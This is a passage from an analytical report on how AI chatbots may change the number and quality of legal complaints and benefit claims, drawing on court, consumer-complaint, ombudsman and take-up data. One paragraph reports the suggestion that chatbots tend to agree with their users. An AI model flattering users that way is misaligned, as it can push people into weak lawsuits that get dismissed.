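Cohen-Sasson then analysed the text of 12,842 civil rights and "other statutory" complaints that self-represented plaintiffs filed between 2018 and 2025. The study scored each complaint on three features common in AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that AI overuses, and a varied vocabulary. It flagged complaints whose average rank was above the 75th percentile. Some complaints from before ChatGPT were also flagged, so their share serves as the baseline. The flagged share rose above that baseline by 13.9 percentage points among freely written complaints and by 4.3 points among those on court forms, which leave less room for AI's style.

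Among freely written complaints filed since ChatGPT's release, 79.4 percent of the flagged ones came from first-time filers, compared with 70.2 percent of the rest. This weakens the theory that a few habitual litigants are using AI to sue more often. However, filers count as first-time if their name had not appeared earlier in the sample, which includes people who had previously sued only in state court or before 2018.

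Most of the increase seems to have come from plaintiffs other than the poorest. Courts waive the filing fee for people who declare that they cannot afford it, and the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent. Given the quarterly counts, this means that cases with a waiver rose from about 1,760 to 2,310 a quarter, or 31 percent, while cases without one rose by 72 percent. Poor plaintiffs are therefore claiming more, but the gap between them and other plaintiffs has widened, as it did between groups A and B in the earlier invented example.

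Of the 12,842 complaints, 406 flagged cases and 1,911 others had finished. Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the finished flagged cases and 53.6 percent of the others, a gap of 7.5 points with a margin of error of about 5 points. Flagged cases also ended more often before the defendant had answered, 47.8 percent against 39.0 percent. Plaintiffs won 3 of the 47 flagged cases that reached a clear judgment and 28 of the 333 others, which is too few to compare.

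Part or all of the gap in dismissals could come from timing. Flagged complaints became more common each year, so they tend to be newer, and new cases that have already finished are mostly ones that ended quickly. Suppose half of all cases end in dismissal after four months and half settle after 14, whoever wrote the complaint. If half of the flagged cases are less than a year old, and all of those are past four months, then 67 percent of the finished flagged cases are dismissals. If only 30 percent of the other cases are that new, 59 percent of the finished ones are dismissals. The 8-point gap in this example is about as large as the real one, though AI made no difference to any case. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges the general problem. Comparing flagged and unflagged complaints from the same quarter, after the same number of days, would show how much of the gap remains.

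If some of it remains, there are several plausible causes. Flagged complaints cite more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4. But federal judges look for specific facts that make the claim plausible, and AI may supply the citations without drawing out the facts, as the models in DLawBench did with hesitant clients. Cohen-Sasson also suggests that AI removes two filters, the work of writing a complaint and the lawyer who says a case is weak, and suggests that chatbots tend to agree with their users.

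A dismissed claim may still have been valid. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer, told Law360 Pulse about an opponent who filed five or six very long amended complaints that he thinks AI helped to write. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed the case. Tyminski thought she could have recovered something with a lawyer. On his account, AI helped her to bring a valid claim but also contributed to its dismissal. Cohen-Sasson proposes having people judge the merits of a sample of complaints, which would show how common such cases are.

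### Debt, weaker enforcement and other explanations

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy attribute too much of the rise in self-represented filings to AI. American household debt had reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more people were falling behind on car loans and credit cards. People in debt get sued and cannot pay for a lawyer. Self-represented filings also rose by 42 percent between 2008 and 2012, after the financial crisis, when chatbots could not have caused the increase.

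The court data are evidence against part of this argument. People sued by lenders are defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Hardship could still produce more plaintiffs, such as homeowners suing a lender over a foreclosure. But it should also have raised the share of plaintiffs with fee waivers, and that share fell. This is not conclusive evidence against hardship, because someone with a job and large debts may not qualify for a waiver. The size of the rise during the financial crisis depends on the years and the source. Law360 Pulse gives nearly 13 percent for 2007 to 2013.

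Georgetown Law also points out that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT. In the case-level database, the self-represented share was 14.1 percent in 2019, 12.5 percent in 2021 and 14.1 percent again in 2022, so this early rise only reversed the fall during the pandemic. But in Cohen-Sasson's quarterly data, the share in the year before ChatGPT was 13.1 percent, already above the long-run average of 11.3 percent. The share in the latest year was 19.6 percent, so about a fifth of the rise from the long-run average happened before the public could use ChatGPT.

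Cohen-Sasson's main test for AI's influence is an interrupted time series, which extends the old trend and measures how far the new figures depart from it:

share = old level + old trend × time + jump + extra trend × time since ChatGPT

The old trend was almost flat. The share jumped 1.1 points at ChatGPT's release, which could be due to chance, but it then rose 0.73 points a quarter faster than before. By the end of fiscal 2025 it was about 8 points above where the old trend would have put it. We would expect a slow climb as a new technology spreads, but also from growing debt or anything else that built up over the same three years, and the method cannot separate these causes.

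Of Georgetown Law's explanations for the rise in self-represented cases, the drop in federal enforcement has the clearest start date. The reply describes an administration that had rolled back 42 enforcement actions at the consumer finance regulator by October 2025 and frozen new civil rights litigation at the Justice Department, leaving people to sue for themselves. This cannot explain the rise of about 4,100 cases in fiscal 2024, which ended before that administration took office, but it could explain some of the rise of about 10,000 in fiscal 2025. It would help to check whether monthly filings rose more after January 2025 in civil rights and consumer credit cases than in contract disputes, which federal agencies do not enforce.

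Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that nobody had shown AI causing a lawsuit that would not otherwise have come to court. Neither paper shows this, and Shah and Levy call their work descriptive. The whole country gained access to chatbots at once, so there is no group without access to compare with. The late acceleration, the spread across states and the concentration among plaintiffs still make AI a likely contributor, but we can't tell from the data how much of the increase it explains.

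### How far to trust an AI detector

Text analysis gives more direct evidence that claimants use AI. Shah and Levy ran 200 federal complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged 1 of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1.0 percent in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18.0 percent in early 2026. With 200 complaints a year, the 2026 figure could be anywhere from about 13 to 24 percent.

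The sample includes complaints by lawyers, although Georgetown Law describes all the complaints as filed by self-represented people. Lawyers' complaints probably make up a larger share of the sample than of complaints filed in court, because the sample comes from an archive to which lawyers, journalists and researchers upload documents. The 18 percent is therefore the share of all sampled complaints that contain AI text, and it is weak evidence of how many self-represented people use AI.

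Georgetown Law objects that nobody had tested Pangram on legal writing. Shah and Levy's check on old complaints largely answers this, because Pangram flagged only one in 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, when any flag must be a false alarm. But the check is weaker evidence about non-native English speakers, who are Georgetown Law's main concern. Liang's 2025 dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, reports tests of seven widely used detectors on English exam essays by non-native speakers. (This is not the Liang who tested tenancy advice in New South Wales.) The detectors labelled more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds.

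Detectors made these errors because they treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a small vocabulary write predictably. When Liang had ChatGPT enrich the wording of the non-native speakers' essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them. A claimant who wrote alone in a second language could therefore be flagged while one who used AI to polish the text was not. Pangram, a newer detector, seems far more accurate, but few of the old complaints in Shah and Levy's sample are likely to come from people writing alone in a second language. Running Pangram on a few hundred such complaints from before 2023 would show how often it wrongly flags them.

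Detectors also miss a lot of AI-written text. In Liang's tests, asking ChatGPT to use more literary language cut detection of AI-written college essays from as much as 100 percent to 13 percent or less. Georgetown Law cites a study in which paraphrasing reduced detection from 70.3 to 4.6 percent. The rise in flagged complaints is therefore a low estimate of the rise in AI use. If Pangram misses one AI complaint in five, the true figure for early 2026 is about 22 percent. A falling detection rate could also reflect better writing by AI rather than less use of it.

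These tools cannot detect the AI use that matters most for claiming, which is asking for advice. If someone asks a chatbot whether their dismissal was lawful and then writes the complaint unaided, the complaint contains no AI text to detect. Courts and ombudsmen also should not use a detector to decide how to treat an individual claim, because even if false positives are rare, each one would affect someone who had done nothing unusual.

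### Complaints about banks and lenders

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) passes consumers' complaints to the companies concerned and publishes many of them, with the company's response. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, used 687,241 of these complaints from January 2022 onwards. Instead of classifying each complaint, they estimated the AI share of all the text at once. They treat the frequency of each word as a mixture:

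observed frequency = (1 − α) × frequency in human text + α × frequency in AI text

The value of α that best fits all the words is the estimated share of AI-assisted text. The method doesn't classify individual complaints, so errors about individual writers matter less. It falsely estimated a share of 1.5 percent before ChatGPT's release, then estimated 15.3 percent in August 2023 and 17.7 percent a year later. The estimate may have levelled off because most people who wanted to use AI already did, or because AI writing had become harder to recognise.

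| Kind of area | AI-assisted share of text, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Highly urban | 18.2% |
| Less urban | 10.9% |
| Fewer graduates than the state median | 19.9% |
| More graduates than the state median | 17.4% |
| Highly urban, fewer graduates | 21.4% |
| Highly urban, more graduates | 17.8% |

The education result is unexpected because new technologies usually reach educated areas first. It also seems to conflict with the Legal Ombudsman's survey, in which people with more education were more likely to use AI for a complaint. Both can be right, because the CFPB figures describe areas, and the people who complain in an area with few graduates may be its graduates. The two studies also cover different countries, years and kinds of complaint. A deployer that wants to know who is using AI to claim should ask individuals.

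Shin and colleagues used the same database to test whether such complaints succeed more often. Their detector, set to a strict threshold, marked 9.8 percent of complaints as probably AI-written by March 2024. Companies gave some kind of relief, such as money or a corrected record, in 49.3 percent of the probably AI-written complaints and 39.9 percent of the probably human-written ones.

AI users may differ from other complainants in ways that affect the outcome. To allow for this, Shin and colleagues used two measures of each complainant's area, how many homes had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. Both predicted AI use, and neither predicted relief before ChatGPT existed. If these measures affect relief only through AI use, they can isolate AI's effect, which Shin and colleagues put at 6.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval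 4.9 to 8.9). But they predict AI use only weakly, so an estimate that depended on them should have a much wider interval. The estimate probably depends more on comparing complaints with similar content than on the area measures.

The experiments are firmer evidence. Shin and colleagues took real complaints, had ChatGPT make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts, and asked people how likely they would be to offer compensation on a scale from 1 to 7. The edited versions scored about 0.3 points higher, among both the general public and people who had worked in finance. When the edited and original complaints were the same length, the gain was about 0.17 points. The differences are small and the decisions were hypothetical, but they show that wording alone can influence the result.

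Shin and colleagues call AI an equaliser because the people who used it seemed to have poorer prospects without it. But it only helps those who use it, and if a company's staff respond to polished writing, someone with the same facts and a clumsy letter gets less. Shin and colleagues suggest that regulators check whether companies treat factually similar complaints alike. Neither study of the CFPB data measured whether AI led more people to complain.

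### British ombudsmen and tribunals

The Legal Ombudsman publishes yearly figures from April to March.

| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New complaints received | 10,447 | 14,259 | +36.5% |
| Complaints accepted | 7,203 | 8,412 | +16.8% |
| Complaints resolved | 8,270 | 8,199 | −0.9% |
| Total remedies awarded | £3.71m | £3.70m | −0.2% |

New complaints grew much faster than accepted ones. Some new complaints were still waiting for assessment, and others may have been premature or outside the ombudsman's powers, so the table does not show whether the quality of complaints fell. Remedies did not grow, because the ombudsman resolved no more complaints than before. Extra complaints cannot lead to extra remedies until the ombudsman resolves them, whatever their merit.

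Complaints about buying and selling homes accounted for 886 of the 1,209 additional complaints accepted. They rose by 41 percent, while complaints in all other areas together rose by about 6 percent. Clients in every area have access to chatbots, so AI alone does not explain the difference. The ombudsman's data suggest that delays, poor communication and problems with registering ownership after the sale contributed. A rush of purchases before a tax change in April 2025 may have added to these problems. A quarter of complainants reported that their lawyer had never sent a final response, which can lead a client to go to the ombudsman without any help from AI.

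If AI were mainly prompting weak complaints, the ombudsman should be rejecting more of them after investigation. It found poor service in 72 percent of the complaints it investigated. In immigration, accepted complaints rose by 49 percent and the share of investigated complaints with poor service fell by eight points, as it would if complaints were getting weaker. But that share was still 70 percent, and the fall could easily be due to chance because the ombudsman investigated only about 56 immigration complaints to an outcome.

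Employment tribunals are a better place to study the effect of making claims easier, because the government once charged fees for them. From July 2013 to July 2017, workers in Great Britain had to pay up to £1,200 to take a case to a hearing. Claims fell by roughly two thirds, as the UK Supreme Court noted when it struck the fees down. The share of claims that succeeded also fell, but it should have risen if the fees had mainly put off people with weak cases. If AI makes claiming easier, it may bring in both strong and weak claims, and we won't be able to tell the proportions from the rise in numbers alone.

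The fees began on a known date, but AI use spread gradually and will overlap with other changes. From January 2027, employees in Great Britain will need six months' service instead of two years before they can claim unfair dismissal. Tribunals will receive more claims as a result, and an analyst who attributes that increase to AI will be wrong. Claims about unpaid wages, which the change does not affect, could serve as a comparison.

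The impressions of people who work in courts are best kept separate from the counts. A staff lawyer at the federal court in Minnesota said that filings by people other than prisoners had gone up by 50 percent from about March 2025. The court's own records can confirm or correct that figure, which compares with a national rise of 32 percent in self-represented cases that year. A judge there, Patrick Schiltz, complained in dismissing a case that litigants cannot "dump hundreds of pages of documents" on a court, but he was reacting to one case. Judges and ombudsmen remember a 300-page filing more easily than a short, clear one. Their impressions are still useful for deciding what to count, such as the length of each filing.

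### Looking for one adviser's effect

A deployer will rarely be able to detect its own assistant's effect in national court statistics. Suppose a court receives about 2,000 housing claims a month, and the number usually varies by about 100 from month to month. If an assistant advises 300 tenants with valid claims each month and raises the share who pursue them by 10 percentage points, 30 more tenants will do so. Most of them will only message their landlord and never go to court, so even this large effect would be hard to distinguish from the normal monthly variation.

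The deployer should therefore pick the record closest to the first request. For a council, this might be the log of repair complaints, and for a shop, refund requests. The deployer needs at least two or three years of monthly figures from before the launch, to allow for cold winters and holiday sales. It also needs a comparison that the assistant could not have affected, such as repair complaints in a neighbouring council that has no assistant. If the assistant launches in different areas at different times, the records can supply the results for the staged roll-out described earlier, without a survey.

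Records become more useful when the deployer can link them to conversations. It can ask users for permission to look up their case by reference number, since searching by surname alone produces false matches. It can compare the outcomes of those cases with the outcomes of similar cases from the same month, measuring both after the same number of days. Users who agree may be more organised than others, so the comparison cannot show what the assistant caused. But it can reveal particular failures, such as a run of claims rejected for being late after the assistant gave the wrong deadline.

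### Rising caseloads and discouraged users

The Legal Ombudsman's caseload grew by more than a third in the same year that 47 percent of people in its survey said AI had put them off complaining and 32 percent said it had encouraged them. The survey covered complaints about all regulated services and the caseload only those about lawyers. But the two findings would be compatible even if they covered the same people, because complaints can rise if many of the discouraged people would have given up anyway, as in the earlier example of 100 users.

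A larger caseload can also hide the people AI has discouraged from complaining. Suppose AI discourages 100 people who would have complained and prompts 250 who would not have. The ombudsman receives 150 more complaints and could reasonably conclude that AI had, on balance, made complaining easier, but its files would not show whether the 100 had better grounds than the 250.

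## Estimating the claims that were never made

Complaint records list only the people who came forward. They leave out both people who never had a problem and people whose adviser talked them out of a valid claim. The number of complaints is the number of wrongs multiplied by the share of wronged people who complain, so 1,000 wrongs and a complaint rate of 20 percent produce 200 complaints. If complaints then fall to 150, the number of wrongs may have fallen to 750, or it may still be 1,000, with 15 percent of wronged people complaining.

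Workplace sexual harassment in the United States shows how hard it is to tell whether claims fell because there were fewer violations or because fewer victims came forward. Between 2000 and 2015, formal sexual harassment charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, fell by 37 percent, while the share in which the worker also reported retaliation rose from 52 to 72 percent. Dahl and Knepper (2022) point out in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* that employers may have improved their behavior or may have grown more effective at scaring workers out of reporting.

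Claims can also rise and fall while the number of entitled people hardly changes. Pension Credit tops up the incomes of poorer pensioners in Great Britain. In July 2024 the government announced that only pensioners on Pension Credit or similar benefits would get the Winter Fuel Payment, which helps with heating bills. Over the next year the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) received 320,300 Pension Credit applications, 44 percent more than in the year before, according to its *Pension Credit applications and awards* (2025). Ministers restored the payment to most pensioners in June 2025. Applications then fell 34 percent from their 2024/25 level to 211,125 in 2025/26, according to DWP's *Pension Credit applications and awards* (2026). Pensioners' incomes had not suddenly risen, but the publicity had faded and most pensioners no longer needed Pension Credit to get the fuel payment.

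### Comparing people who noticed with people who did not

Felstiner and colleagues proposed a way to study people who do not know they have been harmed. Suppose 30 percent of people exposed to a certain level of radiation develop cancer, and a study of one exposed group finds that only 10 percent know they are ill. Two thirds of the sick are then unaware. The researcher cannot identify them, but can still test what kinds of people tend to notice. If schooling helps people notice, the 10 percent who know should have more years of it, on average, than the other 90 percent.

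This comparison understates the difference, because most of the 90 percent are healthy. Suppose the sick average 12 years of schooling, like everyone else, and those who know they are ill average 13. The unaware sick must then average 11.5 years, 1.5 fewer than those who know. But the 90 percent as a whole average 11.9, so the researcher sees a gap of only 1.1 years.

The inference also assumes that schooling is unrelated to who falls ill. If people with less schooling live closer to the test site, more of the sick will have little schooling. The comparison could then show no gap, even though educated people notice their illness far more often.

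Late flights are a modern example. Passengers on flights covered by British rules who arrive at least three hours late are usually entitled to a fixed sum. Flight records show which planes were late, so researchers don't have to question passengers and risk reminding them of their rights. If 30 of every 1,000 passengers were entitled to the money and 10 of them claimed it, two thirds of the valid claims were never made. A researcher with the airline's passenger lists could compare claimants with other people on the same late flight, which would keep people who weren't delayed out of the comparison. A delay also affects everyone on board, whatever their education.

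The same test can compare passengers by whether they used an AI adviser instead of by schooling. If the wrong answer about flight compensation that every tool gave in the Which? test led passengers to give up, people who had asked an AI should make up a smaller share of claimants than of the other passengers on the plane. They might also be underrepresented for other reasons, such as being less determined to begin with, so the result would need to be followed up with a trial.

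### Counting the people entitled to a benefit

Governments estimate take-up by comparing the people who receive a benefit with an independent count of those entitled to it. DWP's *Background information and methodology for financial year ending 2024* (2025) describes how this works for pensioners:

1. Analysts count the recipients from payment records, leaving out people in care homes.
2. Interviewers survey households about their income, savings and housing. In the year to March 2024 they reached just over 16,000 households, about 5,000 of them pensioners.
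3. Analysts link the answers to payment records, which they managed for over 95 percent of respondents. This matters because people confuse Pension Credit with the State Pension and may not know that they receive it.
4. A computer model applies the benefit rules to the households without the benefit and picks out those who were entitled to it.
5. Analysts scale the results up to the whole population and calculate the rate:

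take-up = recipients ÷ (recipients + entitled people who do not receive the benefit)

By this method, 38 percent of entitled pensioner families were not getting Pension Credit. They missed out on an average of £2,600 a year, or £2.1 billion in all, according to Age UK's *1.1 million women pensioners live in poverty*. Those sums imply about 800,000 families. IFA Magazine's *Call for stronger pension awareness as almost a million retirees miss out* gives the official headline figure of up to 910,000, probably the top of the estimated range. At that figure, take-up would be about 59 percent instead of 62, so even a large national survey leaves an uncertainty of around 3 points.

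The previous edition, DWP's *Income-related benefits* (2024), gave a headline figure of up to 760,000, based on a survey that included almost 8,000 pensioner households. The later survey had a smaller sample, which widens the range of the estimate, and some of the apparent rise of 150,000 could come from that.

The method depends on the survey reaching non-claimants as easily as claimants. Only 32 percent of the households approached took part, and someone who ignores letters about benefits may well ignore a letter about a survey. DWP accepts that the survey could include far too many or too few non-claimants, and that weighting the answers cannot correct for this. The estimates also arrive late. Those for the year to March 2024 came out in October 2025, and in a minister's answer of 30 November 2026, recorded in UK Parliament's *Pensioners* (2026), the latest figures were for the year to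 March 2025. A deployer who relied on them would wait more than a year and a half to learn that an assistant had put people off claiming. The data also do not include people's reasons for not claiming.

Take-up is easiest to estimate when entitlement depends on facts an interviewer can ask about, such as age and income. Whether a dismissal was unfair depends on the employer's reasons and procedure, which a survey of workers cannot establish. Sometimes even the number of recipients is uncertain. The Scottish Government's *Take-up Rates of Scottish Benefits* (2025) gives no rates for disability and carer benefits, because Scotland's new agency and the DWP were each still paying some of the claimants.

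The survey is also too small to show differences between places. DWP's *Analysis of households potentially eligible for Pension Credit* (2025) instead merged administrative records covering nearly every pensioner household. It estimated that 83 percent of eligible households in Tower Hamlets, in inner London, received Pension Credit, compared with 44 percent in the rural Cotswold district. Receipt was also much lower among households entitled to less than £5 a week (30 percent) than among those entitled to more than £150 (86 percent).

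This is close to the comparison Felstiner and colleagues proposed. Among households that received Pension Credit, 63 percent had claimed an out-of-work benefit in the previous 20 years, compared with 36 percent of those that seemed eligible but did not receive it. Having claimed before may make it easier to claim again.

But the records do not include savings, so the analysts counted some households as eligible whose savings disqualified them. DWP warns that there are probably more of these households in affluent areas, which makes receipt there look lower than it is. The gap in past claiming may have the same cause, since people who have spent time out of work tend to have less saved. This is the same problem as with schooling and radiation, because wealth affects both who is entitled and who claims.

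### Using repeat reports of the same problem

When a tree falls in a New York street, several people may report it. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, use the repeats to separate two explanations for a neighbourhood with few reports, that few trees fall there or that residents seldom call. The first report establishes that the tree is down. The number of further reports before an inspector arrives then shows how readily people in that neighbourhood report things:

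reporting rate = repeat reports ÷ days from first report to inspection

Both numbers are totals for all incidents in the neighbourhood. If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, the average wait between a tree falling and the first report is 1 divided by the reporting rate.

In an invented example, two neighbourhoods each have 100 reported incidents, and each set of incidents is followed for a total of 1,000 days. Residents of the first neighbourhood make 100 repeat reports, or 0.1 a day, so the average wait for a first report is 10 days. Residents of the second make 25, so the average wait is 40 days. If an unreported problem goes away after 30 days, the chance that it is never reported is e^(−30 × daily rate), which is 5 percent in the first neighbourhood and 47 percent in the second. The 100 reported incidents therefore imply about 105 real ones in the first neighbourhood and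 190 in the second.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to reports about New York's street trees and to more than 900,000 reports to two Chicago departments. They estimated that a hazardous tree of average size waited 2.2 days to be reported in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. For root damage to pavements or sewers, the wait was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Reporting was faster in neighbourhoods with more graduates, higher incomes and a larger share of white residents. Counting incidents per tree would not have revealed this, because neighbourhoods with more reported incidents per tree were, if anything, slightly slower to report each one.

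The method needs several people who can each see the problem and who decide separately whether to report it. It also needs an agency that logs repeat reports and can remove those from the same caller, so that a tenant who rings five times is counted once. Liu and colleagues say that the method does not easily handle private problems such as bed bugs in a flat, where the people affected are likely to talk to each other. Most legal problems are private in this sense. The method best suits shared problems, such as a broken lift or a boiler that heats a whole block, but even there a lobby notice that an engineer is coming would stop other tenants from reporting the fault. The reporting rate also depends on both noticing a problem and deciding to act on it, so we cannot tell from a low rate whether people failed at naming, blaming or claiming.

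### Reading the share of complaints that succeed

Dahl and Knepper estimated under-reporting from the quality of the complaints workers filed. In their model, a harassed worker weighs the gains from a successful charge against the risk of being fired for making it. A worker stands to gain more when the harassment is worse, so each worker stays silent unless it passes some threshold of severity. If losing a job would hurt workers more, the threshold rises, workers stop reporting the milder cases, and a larger share of the remaining charges should succeed.

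North Carolina provided a test in July 2013, when it cut the maximum total unemployment benefit from about $14,000 to $7,000, so a worker who complained and lost their job would be much worse off than before. The EEOC counts a charge as having merit if the employer settles, the worker withdraws it after receiving something, or investigators find reasonable cause. The share of North Carolina's sexual harassment charges with merit was 21 percent before the cut and rose by 7 percentage points afterward, relative to other southern states that had not changed their benefits. The number of charges hardly moved, so a count of complaints would have missed this change.

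To estimate how many charges were missing, Dahl and Knepper asked how many extra ones would bring the share back down. Workers filed 778 charges after the cut, and 192 had merit, or 24.7 percent. Without the cut, the share would have been 7 points lower, at 17.7 percent. If x is the number of missing charges and p is the share of them with merit, then:

(192 + p·x) ÷ (778 + x) = 0.177

If p, the share of missing charges that would have succeeded, is zero, the equation gives 307 missing charges. Dahl and Knepper chose zero because it gives the smallest estimate, but it also assumes that none of the missing charges would have succeeded. If one in ten would have, the equation gives about 705 missing charges, of which about 70 had merit. The estimated number of suppressed valid claims therefore depends heavily on p, which nobody can observe.

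The method assumes that the agency judges cases by the same standard throughout and that people with weaker cases drop out first. It also has to separate changes in reporting from changes in the wrongs themselves. In Dahl and Knepper's model, employers who expect fewer complaints allow worse harassment, which raises the merit share further. The higher share still points to under-reporting, but the 307 does not measure under-reporting alone.

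Pension Credit claims roughly fit the threshold model. When applications fell after the government reversed its winter fuel decision, the share of claims that succeeded rose from 53 to 61 percent, according to AJ Bell's *Pension credit claims drop as dust settles after winter fuel payment U-turn*. But Workplace Journal's *Pension Credit applications see sharp annual decline* (2026) reports that the number of awards fell by nearly 43,000, to 138,165. The DWP had decided about 116,000 fewer claims, so roughly 37 percent of the missing claims would have succeeded. That is below the average success rate, but an official who tracked only that rate would have seen an improvement and missed the loss of valid claims.

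In British employment tribunals, by contrast, fees cut both the number of claims and the share that succeeded. This may be because the fees put off people with good cases worth little money, who had the least to gain from paying.

Misinformation may not follow the threshold model either. A worker who fears being fired has a reason to consider how strong their case is. But if a chatbot wrongly tells a worker that no right exists, the worker will drop a strong case as readily as a weak one, so the success rate may not change.

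### One district, three methods

In a hypothetical district, 10,000 pensioner households are entitled to Pension Credit and 6,500 receive it, a take-up of 65 percent. In a normal year, 1,300 households apply and 800 succeed, replacing 800 who stop receiving it. The council then launches an assistant that wrongly tells homeowners they cannot claim, although the value of the home a person lives in does not count. In its first year the mistake stops 300 valid claims, so by the end of the year 6,200 households receive the benefit and take-up is 62 percent.

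The national survey would miss this drop. Great Britain has about 350 local authorities, so a sample of 5,000 pensioner households includes about 14 in a typical one, and most of those are not entitled to anything. Local administrative records could reveal it, because the drop is 300 awards and chance alone would usually change the number by no more than about 55 either way. But national news can also change the number of claims considerably, as the winter fuel announcement did, so an analyst would need to compare the district with similar ones where take-up stayed at 65 percent. The missing savings data would matter less here, because the same error affects both years. However, the DWP published its local analysis as a one-off, and a single year's figures cannot show a fall.

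Repeat reports would not help estimate missed Pension Credit claims, because each household claims only its own. They could reveal a second mistake by the same assistant. Suppose it also tells tenants in council blocks that there is no point reporting a broken shared boiler. Someone always calls eventually, so the council logs 100 breakdowns a year both before and after the launch. In both years, the times between the first call and sending an engineer add up to 200 days. If repeat calls during those days fall from 400 to 300, the reporting rate drops from 2 a day to 1.5, and the average time from breakdown to first call rises from 12 hours to 16.

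The success rate could rise or fall, depending on who else the wrong answer about homeowners discourages from claiming. Each of the last three rows of the table includes the same loss of 300 valid claims.

| Who drops out | Valid claims | Invalid claims | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (before the launch) | 800 | 500 | 62% |
| People with valid and invalid claims, at the same rate | 500 | 313 | 62% |
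| Only people with valid claims | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Mostly people with invalid claims | 500 | 100 | 83% |

Someone applying the threshold model would detect the suppression only in the last row. In the third row they would conclude that people had become more willing to claim, although 300 people with good cases had stopped claiming. The analyst needs at least the number of successful claims, which falls by 300 in every case, as well as the success rate.

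### What a deployer can count for itself

A deployer without access to government records can still use published data. The DWP publishes an estimated Pension Credit receipt rate for every local authority, which helps identify where many people are missing out, but not whether an assistant contributed. New York and Chicago publish their residents' reports, and Liu and colleagues have released their code, so a landlord with a log of shared repairs could adapt the method.

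For benefits, the deployer can estimate take-up among its own users with a small survey. It asks a random sample about their age, income, savings and current benefits, applies the eligibility rules, and counts how many of those entitled already receive the money. With 200 entitled people, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. Detecting a drop from 65 to 62 percent would take about 4,000 entitled people before the change and another 4,000 after it, so a small survey can detect only large effects. The survey should tell people what they are entitled to once they have answered. Because this may lead some of them to claim, any later survey should not treat them as unaffected.

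Searches and conversations can help measure how many people have a problem, independently of how many make a claim. During the recession that began in 2007, Google searches for "sexual harassment in the workplace" rose by 150 percent from their January 2004 level, while charges to the EEOC barely changed. Dahl and Knepper took this as a sign that harassment had risen and people were not reporting it. News coverage can also prompt such searches, and people who now ask a chatbot may no longer search, so the chatbot deployer's log could replace search data. If the number of users who describe a withheld deposit stays level while complaints about deposits fall, fewer people may be taking the problem further.

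The best independent count comes from checking for the problem directly. Felstiner and colleagues suggested finding house buyers with unfair loans by reading the loan documents, which does not depend on the buyers noticing anything. A deployer can do the same with a random sample of the tenancy agreements that users upload, provided it has the users' permission and tells them about any unlawful term it finds.

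Landlords in England must have their gas appliances checked every year, and these visits can also be used to count broken heaters that tenants haven't reported. Suppose a housing association with 5,000 flats asks its engineers to do this. They find 100, and the repair log contains 900 reports from the same twelve months. By the take-up formula, the share reported is 900 ÷ (900 + 100), or 90 percent. The two counts cover the same year because every flat gets one visit and an unreported fault normally lasts until then, although the engineers will miss any heater that a tenant paid to mend. If the association also runs the assistant and the 100 tenants agree, it can look up how many of them had asked how to keep a cold flat warm, and read what the assistant told them.

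## Acting on the results

Suppose the housing association reads those conversations and finds that 20 of the 100 tenants with unreported broken heaters had asked its assistant how to keep warm. The assistant gave them tips about curtains and never mentioned repairs. The association should first mend the 20 heaters. It can then change the assistant's answers, pass some questions to people, or have the assistant stop answering them. Each option has drawbacks, and some can also keep tenants from making claims.

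### Changing the answers

An assistant can ask for missing facts before it answers. *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for American regulators, describes two tools at the Los Angeles Superior Court. Use of the traffic assistant more than tripled after the court redesigned it to look up the user's own ticket. A family law chatbot that could not see the facts of a case was 60 percent accurate, which made it too unreliable to release. These were different tools, and more use does not prove better answers. The tenancy study by Liang and colleagues gives more direct evidence. Letting their system ask, decline or refer raised the share of questions that got the right type of response by almost 20 percentage points.

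Extra questions also drive some users away. Suppose 1,000 tenants with valid claims use an assistant that is right 80 percent of the time. At the claim rates used earlier (50 percent after a correct answer, 5 percent after a wrong one), they make 410 claims. The deployer then adds three questions, each of which loses 5 percent of the remaining users, so 857 people reach an answer. If accuracy rises to 92 percent and 30 percent of the people who left still claim, the total is 441. If accuracy rises only to 85 percent, the total is 414, which hardly justifies the questions. The deployer should check who leaves, since hesitant people may find the questions hardest.

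Each answer should state where the rule applies, its date and its legal source. This adds a line of text and needs some upkeep. A tenant in Leeds who reads "under New York law" can tell something is wrong. Ryan and Hardie, by contrast, had to ask whether any English law applied. Few people seem to check AI advice, so the source may be most useful when the tenant forwards it to the landlord.

Every answer should also include the deadline and the free complaint route. The best evidence for this is indirect. In the British refund trial, letters that made the next step plain and easy brought in many more claims. Barely half of dissatisfied legal clients know how to complain to their firm. But giving a deadline later than the real one is worse than giving none, so the assistant should copy deadlines from a list that a specialist keeps up to date.

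If the assistant drafts letters, they should be short and contain one clear request. The Legal Ombudsman's *Data Subject Access Requests, complex complaints and AI* (2026), guidance for law firms, gives the example of a mild-mannered client whose AI-assisted complaint cited five parts of a conduct code and three cases, two of which did not exist. The firm telephoned him and learned that he wanted an apology and some money off his last bill. The matter took about an hour. A less patient firm might have sent a hostile reply. The ombudsman also warns that AI tools may add a formal demand for personal data that the client never meant to make.

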